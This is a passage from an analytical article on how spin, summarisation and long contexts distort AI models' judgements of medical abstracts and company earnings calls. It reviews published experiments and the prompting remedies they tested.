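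The 30 pairs came from an earlier trial with human experts, by Boutron and colleagues (2014). In each pair, one abstract overstated the benefit of a cancer treatment that had shown no significant advantage on any primary outcome. Researchers made the other by editing the spin out of the first, keeping its length within 25 words of the original. Labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drugs' names so that readers could not rely on what they already knew about them.

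One pair describes a trial of two drugs in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. Both versions give the same median times before the cancer progressed, 5.4 months with treatment A and 3.4 months with the comparator, and both report that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43). They present the trial differently:

- The spun version describes treatment A as just as effective as the comparator. It adds that the cancer shrank or stayed stable for at least 24 weeks in 42.2% of patients on treatment A and 36.1% on the comparator, a difference that could also be chance. It concludes that A was "at least as effective", with results slightly in its favour.
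- The neutral version states that treatment A was not more effective, and leaves out those percentages. It adds a second measure with no significant difference, and the proportion of patients who had died: 35.4% with treatment A and 33.5% with the comparator.

Yun and colleagues gave the abstracts to 22 models. Seven were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight were general-purpose open models, and seven were open models specialised in medicine. Each model did three tasks:

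1. **Detect.** The prompt explained what spin is and asked whether the abstract contained any, yes or no.
2. **Interpret.** A separate prompt, which did not mention spin, asked how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Four more questions covered the trial's rigour, its importance, and whether the full paper or a further trial would be interesting.
3. **Simplify.** The prompt asked for a plain-language summary that a fifth-grader could understand. Three of the models then answered the interpretation questions from the summaries alone.

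### Good detection, inflated verdicts

The models detected spin correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o Mini 85%, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract. The medical models averaged 63%, about the same as the other open models at 64%.

Spin raised the models' rating of the treatment's benefit by an average of 3.38 points out of 10, compared with 0.71 for the human experts. Every model's ratings shifted more than the experts'. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged only about two of the 60 abstracts in the detection task, yet its ratings were 2.50 points higher for the spun versions.

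Spin also influenced the experts. They rated trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous than those with neutral abstracts (by 0.59 points) and less important (by 0.38), but still thought the treatments more beneficial. They may have sensed that something was wrong with the abstracts without fully correcting for it, which would be a milder form of the same problem.

Rewriting the abstracts in plain language removed little of their spin, and there is no clear sign that it added any. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the plain-language summaries, it scored those written from spun abstracts 2.47 points higher for benefit than those written from neutral ones. The difference was 3.59 points when GPT-4o Mini was the judge and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. When the same three models rated the original abstracts, spin added 2.50, 3.57 and 4.40 points, which is almost the same.

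OpenBioLLM's summaries of one pair of abstracts show how this can happen without a false statement. The trial tested a treatment for brain tumours. Both summaries say that it slowed the tumours but did not help patients live longer or stay independent for longer. The summary of the spun abstract ends with the slower tumour growth, while the summary of the neutral one ends by saying that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes, so a reader would come away from each with a different impression.

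The request to summarise can't fully explain these results, because the models also rated the benefit higher when asked for their own judgement.

### How much of the shift is a mistake

Part of the 3.38-point difference may be justified, because the two versions of an abstract can report different facts. The spun breast-cancer abstract reports that the cancer shrank or stayed stable in a larger share of the patients on treatment A, while the neutral one reports that slightly more patients on treatment A had died. But the experts read abstracts from the same pairs, and their ratings differed by only 0.71 points, so differences in content probably explain only a small part of the models' difference.

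We also can't tell from the difference which rating is wrong. In the examples that Yun and colleagues print, the neutral abstract concludes that treatment A "was not more effective than" the comparator. When the comparator is an established drug, a new one that works equally well could still help patients, especially those who can't tolerate the old one. A model that took the phrase to mean "useless" would rate the neutral version too low, which would widen the gap just as rating the spun version too high would. A stock phrase could also have made the neutral abstracts easier to recognise, in which case the detection scores overstate how well the models detect spin.

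All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were prompted to answer with a number or a single word and no explanation. Current models usually reason before they answer, and might notice the spin while doing so. Only models rated the simplified summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how lay readers would understand them.

### Labelling spin and detecting it first

If a model has the ability to recognise spin but doesn't use it, a prompt that brings it into play should help. Yun and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, the interpretation prompt stated whether the abstract contained spin, using either the correct label or the model's own answer from the detection task. In the other, a single prompt asked the model to detect spin first and then rate the treatment in the light of its answer. The table shows how many points spin still added to the benefit rating:

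| Model | Original prompt | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then interpret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |

Asking the models to detect spin before rating an abstract worked better on average than giving them the correct label, although their detection was often wrong. A judgement may affect the rating more when the model makes it in the same answer than when the prompt supplies it. Possibly, a model that flagged spin in every abstract also rated them all lower, which would have reduced the gap between the two versions without distinguishing them.

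Every prompt that included a remedy also explained what spin is and told the model to treat abstracts that contain it with more scepticism. The researchers did not test that instruction alone, so it is hard to say which part of the prompts worked.

A remedy can also narrow the gap between the ratings of spun and neutral abstracts without improving the model's judgement, since a model that gave every treatment 0 would have no gap. GPT-4o Mini originally gave 7 to the spun abstract of a cervical screening trial and 3 to the neutral one. After detecting spin first, it gave 4 and 2, so it also lowered its rating of the abstract that had no spin. AlpaCare overcorrected and rated the spun abstracts below the neutral ones. None of the 30 treatments had succeeded on its primary outcome, so the experiment couldn't show whether the remedies would make a model too harsh on a treatment that worked.

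The remedies worked less well on a larger set of 150 real abstracts with spin, which Yun and colleagues collected from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. On this semi-synthetic set, average detection accuracy fell to 60%. Spin added 1.99 points to the benefit rating under the original prompt, 1.05 with correct labels and 2.00 with the models' own labels, so the models' own labels did not help on this question. Detecting spin first reduced the effect, but by less than on the cancer abstracts.

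The smaller starting gap may mean that GPT-4o left some of the spin in. The failure of the models' own labels is easier to explain, because they were only 60% accurate and a wrong label can lead a model to treat a spun abstract as clean.

For an earnings call, the equivalent would be a prompt that asks the model to first list where management's wording goes further than the figures, and then write the summary or give a verdict. This is easy to try and more specific than asking for neutrality, because it tells the model what to look for, but nobody seems to have tested it on a call.

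### The nearest tests since

No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on models released in 2026. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested one part of detection with four older open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The task was to decide whether the outcome a paper reported matched the primary outcome the trial had defined. A mismatch can indicate outcome switching, in which researchers replace a measure that gave disappointing results with one that gave better results. A company does something similar when it tells investors to watch one metric and then presents another.

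A majority vote of three models was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but always answering "different" would have been right for 79%. Telling the models that a partial match should not count backfired for one of them, Llama 3, which then missed two-thirds of the genuine matches, up from about two-fifths. An instruction to be stricter can therefore make a model report differences that aren't there. Ajdovec and colleagues did not test whether outcome switching changed the models' assessment of a treatment.

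Finance researchers have run several related experiments, but each either changed something other than the framing or used a different kind of reader. Hu and Zhao changed the analyst's rating, which is a stated opinion. Matera changed the wording of executives' remarks but did not have a language model judge them.

In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) kept the document fixed and changed the role the prompt gave the model, such as short seller (an investor who profits when a share falls) or risk manager. Twelve open models read passages from 3,575 annual and quarterly reports and gave two scores from −1 to +1. One was supposed to be a neutral reading of the evidence, and only the other was supposed to reflect the role. Yet the four roles with the strongest effects moved the neutral score by 0.20 on average. About 69% of that effect remained when every role read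 the same passages, so most of it came from interpretation rather than from different evidence.

As in the medical result, the slant still got into the neutral score even though the model had a separate place to put the slanted view. Attributing the outlook to the user instead of the model helped a good deal. For the short seller, it typically removed 73% of the remaining shift.

### Whether models treat a company's tone as evidence

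*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to answer this. The researchers tested whether nine models see relationships that the evidence does not support. In the investment task, a model read 36 statements about two unnamed companies and had to buy shares in one. The larger company had 16 positive and 8 negative statements, and the smaller one had 8 and 4. Two-thirds of each company's statements were positive, so the researchers treated an even split between the companies as the neutral result.

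People chose the smaller company 40% of the time, and the models 31% on average. The models varied widely: GPT-5 chose it 9% of the time, GPT-5.2 43%, and the small model Gemma 2 66%. When both companies had 12 statements, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each chose the originally smaller company 43% of the time. GPT-4o had chosen it only 21% of the time before, so the number of statements was clearly a large part of the reason it had favoured the larger company.

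Mai and colleagues considered tone only when analysing the models' written explanations, where "tone bias" is one of many categories. They did not vary the companies' tone. In one example, a model's explanation for preferring a company is that the statements about it are more positive in tone. This shows that tone can appear among a model's stated reasons for investing, but not that it changed the decision, because the stated reasons may not match what produced the answer.

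The study suggests that a large amount of good news can count for more than its proportion warrants. This matters on a call, where management can repeat a favourable point as often as it likes. Still, preferring the larger company is not clearly a mistake, because 16 good reports out of 24 are firmer evidence of a sound business than eight out of 12, provided that the reports are independent. On an earnings call they aren't, since the same few executives make most of the positive statements.

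Asking the models to think step by step reduced their average difference from human choices only a little, from 9 percentage points to 6. A more specific reminder to label each statement and compare the proportions moved a small DeepSeek model from 37% to 52%, but barely changed a small Llama model, which was already close to even.

### A paired test for the invented company

To run a paired test on the invented company from the first section, a researcher would write two versions of the CEO's remarks with the same figures in the same order. The spun version might read:

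> We delivered strong growth, with revenue up 4% to $520m, including $30m from our recent acquisition. Our adjusted operating margin was a strong 15%. After $31.2m of restructuring charges, operating profit was $46.8m, compared with $60m a year ago. We are refining our full-year revenue guidance from $2.15bn to $2.10bn.

The neutral version would be:

> Revenue rose 4% to $520m, including $30m from our recent acquisition. Our adjusted operating margin was 15%. After $31.2m of restructuring charges, operating profit was $46.8m, compared with $60m a year ago. We are lowering our full-year revenue guidance from $2.15bn to $2.10bn.

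*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of financial misinformation, includes a useful checklist for this kind of rewriting. Names, numbers, dates and outcomes, such as a cut in guidance, must stay the same. A rewrite may add one to three stronger adjectives or adverbs, but it fails if it reads like advertising. The checklist would have ruled out Matera's rewrite that turned a quarter in line with expectations into one that beat them.

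The researcher would then show each version to the model in a separate conversation and ask the same question, such as "How strong was this quarter, from 0 to 10?" The rest of the prompt has to be identical, including any role the model is given, because Asaad and colleagues found that a role alone can change the score.

A difference between two scores could still be noise. A model may give different answers when it reads the same text twice, and small edits can change its answers even when its settings make them repeatable. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, dealt with this when they measured how a risk disclosure in a company filing changed a model's investment judgement. They compared the filing with five versions that replaced the disclosure with neutral text of equal length. They also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs for each company, one at a time, to see how far each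 would move the answer.

The same approach works here. The researcher writes five neutral versions that differ only in harmless ways, such as "increased" for "rose", and has the model score each version several times. The effect of the spin is:

spin effect = average score of spun version − average score of the neutral versions

Suppose the spun version averages 6.8 and the five neutral versions average 4.7, 5.2, 5.1, 4.8 and 5.2, for an overall neutral average of 5.0. The spin effect is then 1.8 points. No neutral version is more than 0.3 from the neutral average, so rewording alone is unlikely to explain the effect. If three other companies' calls gave effects of 0.4, 1.1 and −0.1, the average over the four calls would be 0.8. An average over so few calls would be very uncertain, so a real test would need many more.

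Two further questions would help to locate the cause. In separate conversations, the researcher asks the model whether each version contains spin, and asks it to summarise each version. These are the patterns to look for when the summary of the spun version calls the quarter "strong":

| Model detects the spin | Spin raises its verdict | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It took the request to mean repeating the CEO |
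| No | Yes | It did not recognise the spin |
| Yes | Yes | It recognised the spin but did not allow for it |

Only the last pattern calls for a detection step. A model that did not recognise the spin would need outside help to find it.

### Making the test count as evidence about earnings calls

A convincing test would use full earnings call transcripts instead of four sentences, and would include the Q&A, because analysts' questions might counteract the CEO's wording. It would need many companies, and calls more recent than the models' training data, so that the data could not include what happened next. Masking the companies' names would help for the same reason.

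The sample needs good quarters as well as bad ones, because a model that discounts everything a cheerful executive says would do well on a sample of only disappointing results but badly in practice. People who know accounting should write or check the neutral versions, since GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in the medical abstracts it rewrote.

The test keeps the figures identical, so it can measure the effect of adjectives and euphemisms and, with a small change, the effect of order. But it can't measure the effect of leaving out the acquisition, because the two versions would then contain different facts. That needs a separate comparison, and there a less favourable verdict when the acquisition is included could be a correct response to new information.

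More than one model should do the scoring. The models Boustanifar and Mansouri compared agreed less on other qualities than on sentiment. Across 13 measures, including clarity and uncertainty, their rankings of the calls had an average correlation of only 0.52. About a third of the variation came from some models consistently scoring higher than others. A paired test largely removes this variation, since the same model scores both versions. Another third came from models reacting differently to particular calls, which pairing does not remove. The models' stated confidence did not indicate which scores were reliable.

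Analysts should read the same pairs, with each person seeing only one version of a call, to provide a human baseline. In the medical experiment, the human experts provided the comparison needed to judge whether 3.38 points was a lot.

A model may be right to shift its verdict somewhat when a researcher makes the wording more optimistic. The model doesn't know that the wording was changed at random, and on real calls an optimistic CEO is sometimes right. In Matera's estimates, a more optimistic script raised the predicted value of analysts' earnings forecasts by about 35 basis points (0.35% of the share price) and the predicted value of actual earnings by about 26. If those estimates are roughly right, a reader should give some weight to optimism, but only about three-quarters as much as analysts do.

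## How caveats are dropped and facts go unused

A model that ignored every adjective on the invented call could still write a misleading summary. "Revenue rose 4% to $520m" contains no spin, but it sounds like growth in the underlying business unless the summary also mentions the acquisition. A model can drop a qualifying fact like this when it shortens the transcript. Even with the fact in its prompt, it can quote it correctly when asked and still ignore it in its verdict. Executives choose which figures to headline, so the facts that qualify those figures are likely to be less flattering.

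### Measuring whether a summary changes the verdict

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured what shortening does to an investment verdict, and they used earnings calls as well as filings. Their sample was 297 call transcripts and 300 MD&A sections from quarterly reports. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The experiment had four steps:

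1. A model condensed each document into exactly 20 bullet points, about 4 to 5% of its original length.
2. A second model, the decision model, read the full document and estimated the chances of three outcomes for the shares over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% (bear), a gain of more than 5% (bull), or something in between (neutral). The prompt told it to use only the document and to ignore anything it knew about the company.
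3. The decision model made the same estimate from the bullet points alone.
4. The researchers averaged three runs of each reading and compared the results.

The researchers used two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They say a summary has high "information fidelity" if it leads the decision model to the same judgement as the full source does.

A decision flip occurs when the most likely label changes. The flip rate is the share of documents for which this happens:

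flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[top label from summary ≠ top label from source]

Total variation distance also captures smaller movements. It is half the sum of the changes in the three probabilities:

distance = ½ × Σ |probability from summary − probability from source|

Suppose the decision model gives these estimates for one company:

| | Bear | Neutral | Bull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
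| Summary | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Size of change | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The changes add up to 0.60, and the distance is half of that, 0.30. The sum is halved because any probability one label loses is gained by another, so every movement is counted twice. The top label also changed from bull to bear, so this counts as a flip. If the summary had produced 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, the distance would have been 0.10 and the top label would still have been bull.

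The decision models sometimes reached a different decision when given the same full document again. The first row of the next table shows how often this happened, and the other rows show the flip rates for different ways of shortening the document, averaged over the two models.

| Method | Earnings calls | MD&A sections |
|---|---|---|
| No summary, full document reread | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Plain prompt | 24.9% | 31.5% |
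| Summarise in separate chunks | 29.8% | 30.1% |
| Prompt that asks for context | 22.1% | 21.2% |
| Merge two models' summaries | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| Audit two summaries and choose one | 19.9% | 19.5% |

With a plain prompt, the summary changed the verdict on about a quarter of the calls, more than four times as often as rereading did. Software that shortened the text by deleting the words it rated least informative changed the verdict even more often, on 59.7% of calls with one such program.

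*Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026), a commentary for investors, concludes that nobody should trust a tool whose recommendation changes this often. Klement makes the finding sound a little more alarming than it is, because he describes the flips as moves between buy and sell, when a change from bull to neutral also counts. One of his readers also pointed out that the models were cheap and lightweight. This is true of both the models that wrote the summaries and those that judged them, so the flip rates may be lower for the strongest models of late 2026.

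### Which facts disappear

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues used a language model to split each source into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts, such as a comparison, caveat, cause or offsetting result, change how a reader should interpret a headline fact. The rest is boilerplate. In the invented call, the 4% growth would be a headline fact and the acquisition's $30m would be context.

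Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&A sections but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. This share fell much less for earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets.

The researchers then added the missing context facts back to the summaries that had caused a flip and ran the decision model on them again. For MD&A sections, this restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it in 16 to 19%, so the kind of fact mattered, not only the extra text. For calls, the context facts restored the verdict in 33% of cases, and the random or boilerplate facts did so in 19 to 27%. Missing context therefore probably explains some of the flips on calls, but most remained after the researchers put it back.

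Part of the loss may come from the wording of the plain prompt, which allowed "exactly ONE fact or figure" per bullet and told the model not to combine facts. Under that rule, "revenue rose 4%, helped by a $30m acquisition" arguably needs two bullets, and the model may use the second for another fact instead. An investor who asks for a paragraph doesn't impose this rule, but a paragraph has less room than 20 bullets. In a smaller test with 5 to 40 bullets, longer summaries moved the probabilities less, but flips stayed well above the rereading rate.

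The choice of summarising model also matters. Lee and colleagues compared four models, and summaries from any two led to the same verdict on only about 75% of documents. Some models' summaries made verdicts more bearish and others made them more bullish, so summarising does not always favour the company. Measuring changes in sentiment would miss many of these differences.

### Asking for context and auditing the candidates

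The simpler remedy is to prompt the model for 20 points that would help an investor decide, and to instruct it to keep whatever makes a number meaningful, such as last year's figure, the earlier guidance or the effect on margins. The new prompt cut flips on MD&A sections by about a third, from 31.5% to 21.2%, with summaries about as long as before. On calls, the fall from 24.9% to 22.1% could have been chance under either decision model, and it disappeared with five labels instead of three.

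The more elaborate remedy, called Agentic Context Compression, works like this:

1. Two different models each write a summary using the prompt that asks for context.
2. A third model, acting as an auditor, looks for claims on which the two summaries disagree, or that only one of them includes.
3. It searches the source for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. It has to make at least four such checks, and never reads the whole document.
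4. It rates each summary for overclaiming, meaning that the summary is more positive, negative or certain than the source, and for how much of the important material it covers.
5. It picks the summary that overclaims less, or the one with better coverage if they are equal on that. It may not edit either of them, because early trials with editing tended to separate facts from their context again.

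On one Lockheed Martin earnings call, management said it could not yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, a US missile-defence project, and warned that it could not rule out further problems on older programmes. One summary sounded more confident than the executives had, calling munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and leaving out the warning. The other kept both qualifications, and the auditor chose it. Gemini's verdict was neutral on the full transcript and on the chosen summary, but bullish on the rejected one.

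Auditing reduced flips to 19.9% on calls and 19.5% on MD&A sections. It cost about 2.5 cents per call, versus 1.3 cents for the plain prompt. The improvement over the plain prompt is well supported for MD&A sections but less certain for calls, where it was statistically significant with Gemini as the decision model but not with Claude. Lee and colleagues could not show that auditing beats the context prompt alone. Even after auditing, the verdict changed on about three times as many documents as it did on rereading.

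An auditor that starts from disagreements between two summaries can also miss problems they share, such as when both leave out the acquisition or both call the margin "strong".

### Why a perfect echo scores well

Information fidelity measures a summary against the decision model's verdict on the full source. On an earnings call, spin may already have swayed that verdict, as it swayed the models in the medical experiment. If the first row of the worked example were a decision model's response to the invented company's transcript, the critical summary might well produce the second row, which would be a failure on both measures. The echoing summary would probably keep the bull verdict and get a perfect score.

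The context prompt makes this worse in one respect. It includes the instruction to "preserve management's framing when it changes interpretation", which is when an investor might want the framing tested. Lee and colleagues wanted a short text that could stand in for a long one, so the summary was meant to keep management's emphasis. But a low flip rate doesn't show that a summary is free of spin.

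Summaries can be judged against share prices, which are a standard outside the document. Lee and colleagues report a trial in a commercial forecasting product that scored forecasts by how well they ranked companies by next-quarter returns. Audited summaries improved this score by 8.3% compared with the full documents and by 23.8% compared with plain summaries. The paper gives only these relative changes, so it is hard to tell how large the gains were in practice. If the gains hold up, they are evidence against treating the verdict on the full source as the ideal, because the audited summaries led to better forecasts.

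An experiment on medical videos used another outside standard: whether the speaker was right. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) examined 74 long Japanese YouTube videos, 64 of which contained false or misleading health claims. A model given the full transcripts misclassified one of the 64 as sound advice. When it was given summaries instead, it misclassified 32, and its overall accuracy fell from 90.5% to 54.1%. It misclassified nine when given the health-related sentences extracted in their original wording.

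The summaries dropped emotional language and conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I feel that", and gave more prominence to technical and institutional terms. This made rambling speakers sound more authoritative. The result calls for some caution because the model tended to call videos misleading when it read full transcripts, including six of the ten that weren't, and always answering "misleading" would have been right 86% of the time. Both models were also small and dated. But the summary of Disney's 2022 call similarly lost most of the CEO's odd digressions.

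### Facts that a model can find but does not use

A fact can be in the prompt and still not affect the answer. Liu and Liu studied this using the annual reports of twelve US companies. For each company, they wrote one paragraph disclosing a risk, such as a costly legal settlement or a loan condition the company was close to breaching. They checked that the paragraph was consistent with the rest of the report, then added it to a condensed version of the report.

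Then they added accounting and legal prose that had nothing to do with the company, until the whole text was 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens long. A longer text therefore gave the model no new reason to worry less about the risk. The influence of the disclosure is:

influence = sell probability with the disclosure − average sell probability with neutral text in its place

If a model assigns a "sell" recommendation a 33.2% chance with the disclosure and 30% on average without it, the disclosure's influence is 3.2 percentage points. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model what information the text contained about the matter and checked the amounts in its answer.

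The main model was a nine-billion-parameter (9B) version of Qwen3.5, and the table also includes a 27-billion-parameter version. These figures are for texts in which the unrelated prose came first.

| Length in tokens | Influence, 9B model | Companies for which the 9B model found the facts | Influence, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 12 of 12 | 10.5 points |
| 8,000 | 0.5 points | 12 of 12 | 2.6 points |
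| 32,000 | 0.1 points | 12 of 12 | 2.5 points |
| 128,000 | 0.4 points | 12 of 12 | 3.4 points |

Liu and Liu also inserted irrelevant paragraphs for comparison. At 8,000 tokens, the disclosure still had a clearly larger effect on the 9B model than an irrelevant paragraph did when the unrelated prose came after the company's text, but not when it came before. At 32,000 tokens, the disclosure's effect was not clearly larger in either case, though the model could still recite its figures.

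At 128,000 tokens, the model still usually ranked risks correctly by severity, but severity had little effect on its recommendation. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to near-default. At 2,000 tokens, the average sell probability rose by 23 points from the mildest version to the worst. At 128,000, it rose by only 4 points, although the model still ranked pairs of versions correctly 79% of the time, down from 93%.

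More capable models continued to respond to the disclosure in longer texts. The 27B model responded at every length, though much less strongly beyond 2,000 tokens. A commercial model, Qwen3.8-max, instead estimated the company's chance of default. The disclosure raised that estimate by 6.1 points in the shortest text and 3.2 in the longest, where its effect was no longer distinguishable from that of an irrelevant paragraph. The test covered only twelve companies, so the drop from 6.1 to 3.2 points could also be chance. The evidence that models stop using the fact completely is therefore weaker for strong models than for small ones.

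Liu and Liu also tested twenty real disclosures by removing them from complete annual reports. In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, removing the disclosure changed the 27B model's sell probability by an average of 3.7 points, which just missed statistical significance. For the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news, the average change was 4.2 points, which was significant. With the full report, the change was zero, although the model found the disclosure in all twenty cases when asked. The 9B model did not respond to the real disclosures even in the excerpts, so this result comes from only one model.

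Other researchers have seen similar failures outside finance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened mathematics, coding and general-knowledge problems with irrelevant text. At 30,000 tokens, a small Llama model could repeat 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Performance often fell even when the added text was only blank space. The effect varied widely between models, and GPT-4o lost little or nothing on several tasks. In *MemTrace* (2026), a test of AI systems' long-term memory, one system retrieved the evidence for 279 of 300 questions but answered only 59 correctly.

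Giving a model less text can also make its answers worse. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) compared five open models' answers when they had the full text, passages picked out by a search program, or only the evidence they needed. In artificial tests, the models made less use of evidence inside a long text than of the same evidence on its own. But on more realistic questions that combined several facts, they did better with the full text than with the search program's passages. On an earnings call, a search for "revenue" might return the CEO's 4% figure and miss the sentence about the acquisition.

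### Where the influence gets lost

Liu and Liu examined the internals of the 9B model to see how information from a disclosure reaches the verdict. The model has two channels for this: a running summary, held in a fixed-size memory that is updated with each new token, and attention, which retrieves information from stored representations of the earlier text.

To test the running summary, the researchers processed two copies of a document, one with the disclosure and one with neutral text in its place, and swapped the summaries between them. Removing the disclosure from the running summary while leaving it in the stored text cut its influence by about 65%. Including it only in the running summary produced 44% of the influence. To test attention, the researchers blocked the model from looking back at the disclosure, which removed 44 to 48% of its influence. These shares overlap because the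 running summary and attention feed each other, so they do not add up to 100%.

All of these tests used 2,000-token texts, where the disclosure had enough influence to measure. At 128,000 tokens, the model's attention to the disclosure fell to a small fraction of its level at 2,000. The disclosure may also fade from the running summary, since more text has to share the same space, but Liu and Liu did not test that directly. This fading cannot be the whole explanation, because a Llama model without this kind of running summary also stopped responding to the disclosure in long texts.

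Whether the 9B model used the disclosure depended on the total length of the text, and moving the disclosure closer to the question didn't help. In texts of 32,000 tokens or more, the model failed to use it even when it came within about 1,000 tokens of the decision.

### Notes, extra reasoning and restatement

If the fact is in the text but does not reach the verdict, a different procedure might carry it there. Liu and Liu tried three with the 9B model:

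| Procedure | Influence at 2,000 tokens | Influence at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text and decide | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Take notes on each chunk, then decide from the notes | −0.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Repeat the disclosure word for word before the question | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |
| State the facts about the risk, then decide | 12.6 points | 8.5 points |

Taking notes removed the disclosure's influence at both lengths. The researchers found the disclosure missing from all 24 sets of notes at 2,000 tokens, even though the whole text fitted into one chunk. The notes had a length limit, and the model used the space on revenue, expenses and cash. Lee and colleagues found the same loss in filings, where summaries keep the headline figures but omit the qualifying facts. Their chunked summaries also flipped more calls than summaries of the whole transcript. Many systems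 for long documents work in chunks, so an investor may be relying on such notes without knowing it.

Extra reasoning did not help either, at least in Qwen3.8-max, the one commercial model that Liu and Liu tested. At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure raised the model's estimate of default by 3.1 points without reasoning, 2.2 with a little and 0.2 with a lot. At 2,000 tokens, reasoning reduced the disclosure's effect from 6.1 points to about 2.

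The procedure that worked had two steps. The model first answered a specific question about the risk, including the amounts and the current status. The researchers then put that answer directly before the request for a recommendation and kept the full text in the prompt. At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure now raised the sell probability by 8.5 points, and it did so for all twelve companies. When the unrelated prose came after the company's text instead of before it, the increase was 5.5 points.

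A restatement written by the researchers worked as well as one the model wrote itself, but a weaker model's version had less effect. A word-for-word copy in the same position did little, so the form seems to matter more than the author. Copying can sometimes help, though. Du and colleagues had found that having GPT-4o recite the evidence before solving a problem improved its score on one benchmark by up to 4%. When the disclosure was inserted into complete annual reports, restating it raised its influence from slightly below zero to 4.3 points.

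Restatement may well lead a model to give too much weight to the single risk it has just spelled out, though nobody knows the right amount. Restatement roughly quadrupled the disclosure's influence at 2,000 tokens, and an influence of 8.5 points is more than twice what the disclosure had in a short text without restatement. The method also requires someone to know which risk to ask about.

The choice of which facts to restate from an earnings call therefore matters. Restating only the 15% adjusted margin would presumably strengthen management's message. A better restatement would pair each headline figure with the facts that qualify it, putting the acquisition's $30m beside the 4% growth and the fall in operating profit beside the adjusted margin.

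Restatement lists facts without judging anyone's wording, unlike asking a model to detect spin before it interprets a text. A prompt could combine the two steps, though nobody seems to have tested restatement on an earnings call either.

Models also sometimes say a company has not disclosed a figure that is in the documents they were given. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos from company filings, earnings releases and, where available, call transcripts. One system, Codex running GPT-5.5, made this mistake 132 times. In a memo on the retailer Home Depot, it described comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

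Official documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims in these memos, but about four in ten memos contained at least one contradicted claim. In a critical summary, a false claim that management withheld something would be a serious fault. A restatement should therefore quote the passage behind each item and include a claim that something is missing only after a second search.

### How long an earnings call is

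The transcripts in *DeFine* (2024), a dataset of 11,950 earnings calls, average 10,187 tokens. A typical call is slightly longer than the 8,000-token texts in Liu and Liu's experiment, and falls in the range where their 9B model stopped responding to the disclosure. The 27B model's response had already shrunk by three-quarters at 8,000 tokens. A single remark about restructuring charges could plausibly have little effect on a small model's assessment of a full transcript.

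But those experiments used annual reports, and most of the text was unrelated to the company. On a call, almost everything is about the company, and executives and analysts may mention the same fact several times. In Liu and Liu's tests, repeating the disclosure four times increased its influence, but at 128,000 tokens that influence was still less than a third of that of a single mention in the shortest text. Repetition may help management more, because executives decide which points to repeat. Text on similar subjects can also reduce a disclosure's influence. When the added text was other companies' risk disclosures, Qwen3.8-max's response at 2,000 tokens fell from 5.5 points to 3.7. A direct test would insert a qualifying fact into real transcripts of different lengths and measure the change in the verdict.

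If small models do underuse such facts on calls, some of the flips counted as errors may not be errors. Lee and colleagues used their decision models' verdicts on the full transcript as the standard, but those models may have given too little weight to the transcript's caveats. A short summary that put the caveats next to the headlines could lead a model to use them and change its verdict, and the measure would count that change as an error.

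Length also limits how much it helps an investor to supply more documents. The two consecutive transcripts that Google's template requires come to about 20,000 tokens, and an annual report can add 100,000 more. The extra material may contain the figure that contradicts the CEO, but Liu and Liu's evidence suggests the model is more likely to use it if the prompt asks for that figure by name and places the answer beside the CEO's claim.

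## Checking what management says against other evidence

The transcript of the invented call shows that revenue outside the acquisition fell by 2%, but not whether customers bought fewer units or paid lower prices. It also doesn't show whether the restructuring charges are a one-time cost. To find out, an investor needs the company's quarterly report to the SEC, its earlier guidance, the previous call and the figures for the same quarter a year earlier.

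Suppose these documents contain the following facts:

- Outside the acquisition, volumes fell 5% and prices rose about 3%.
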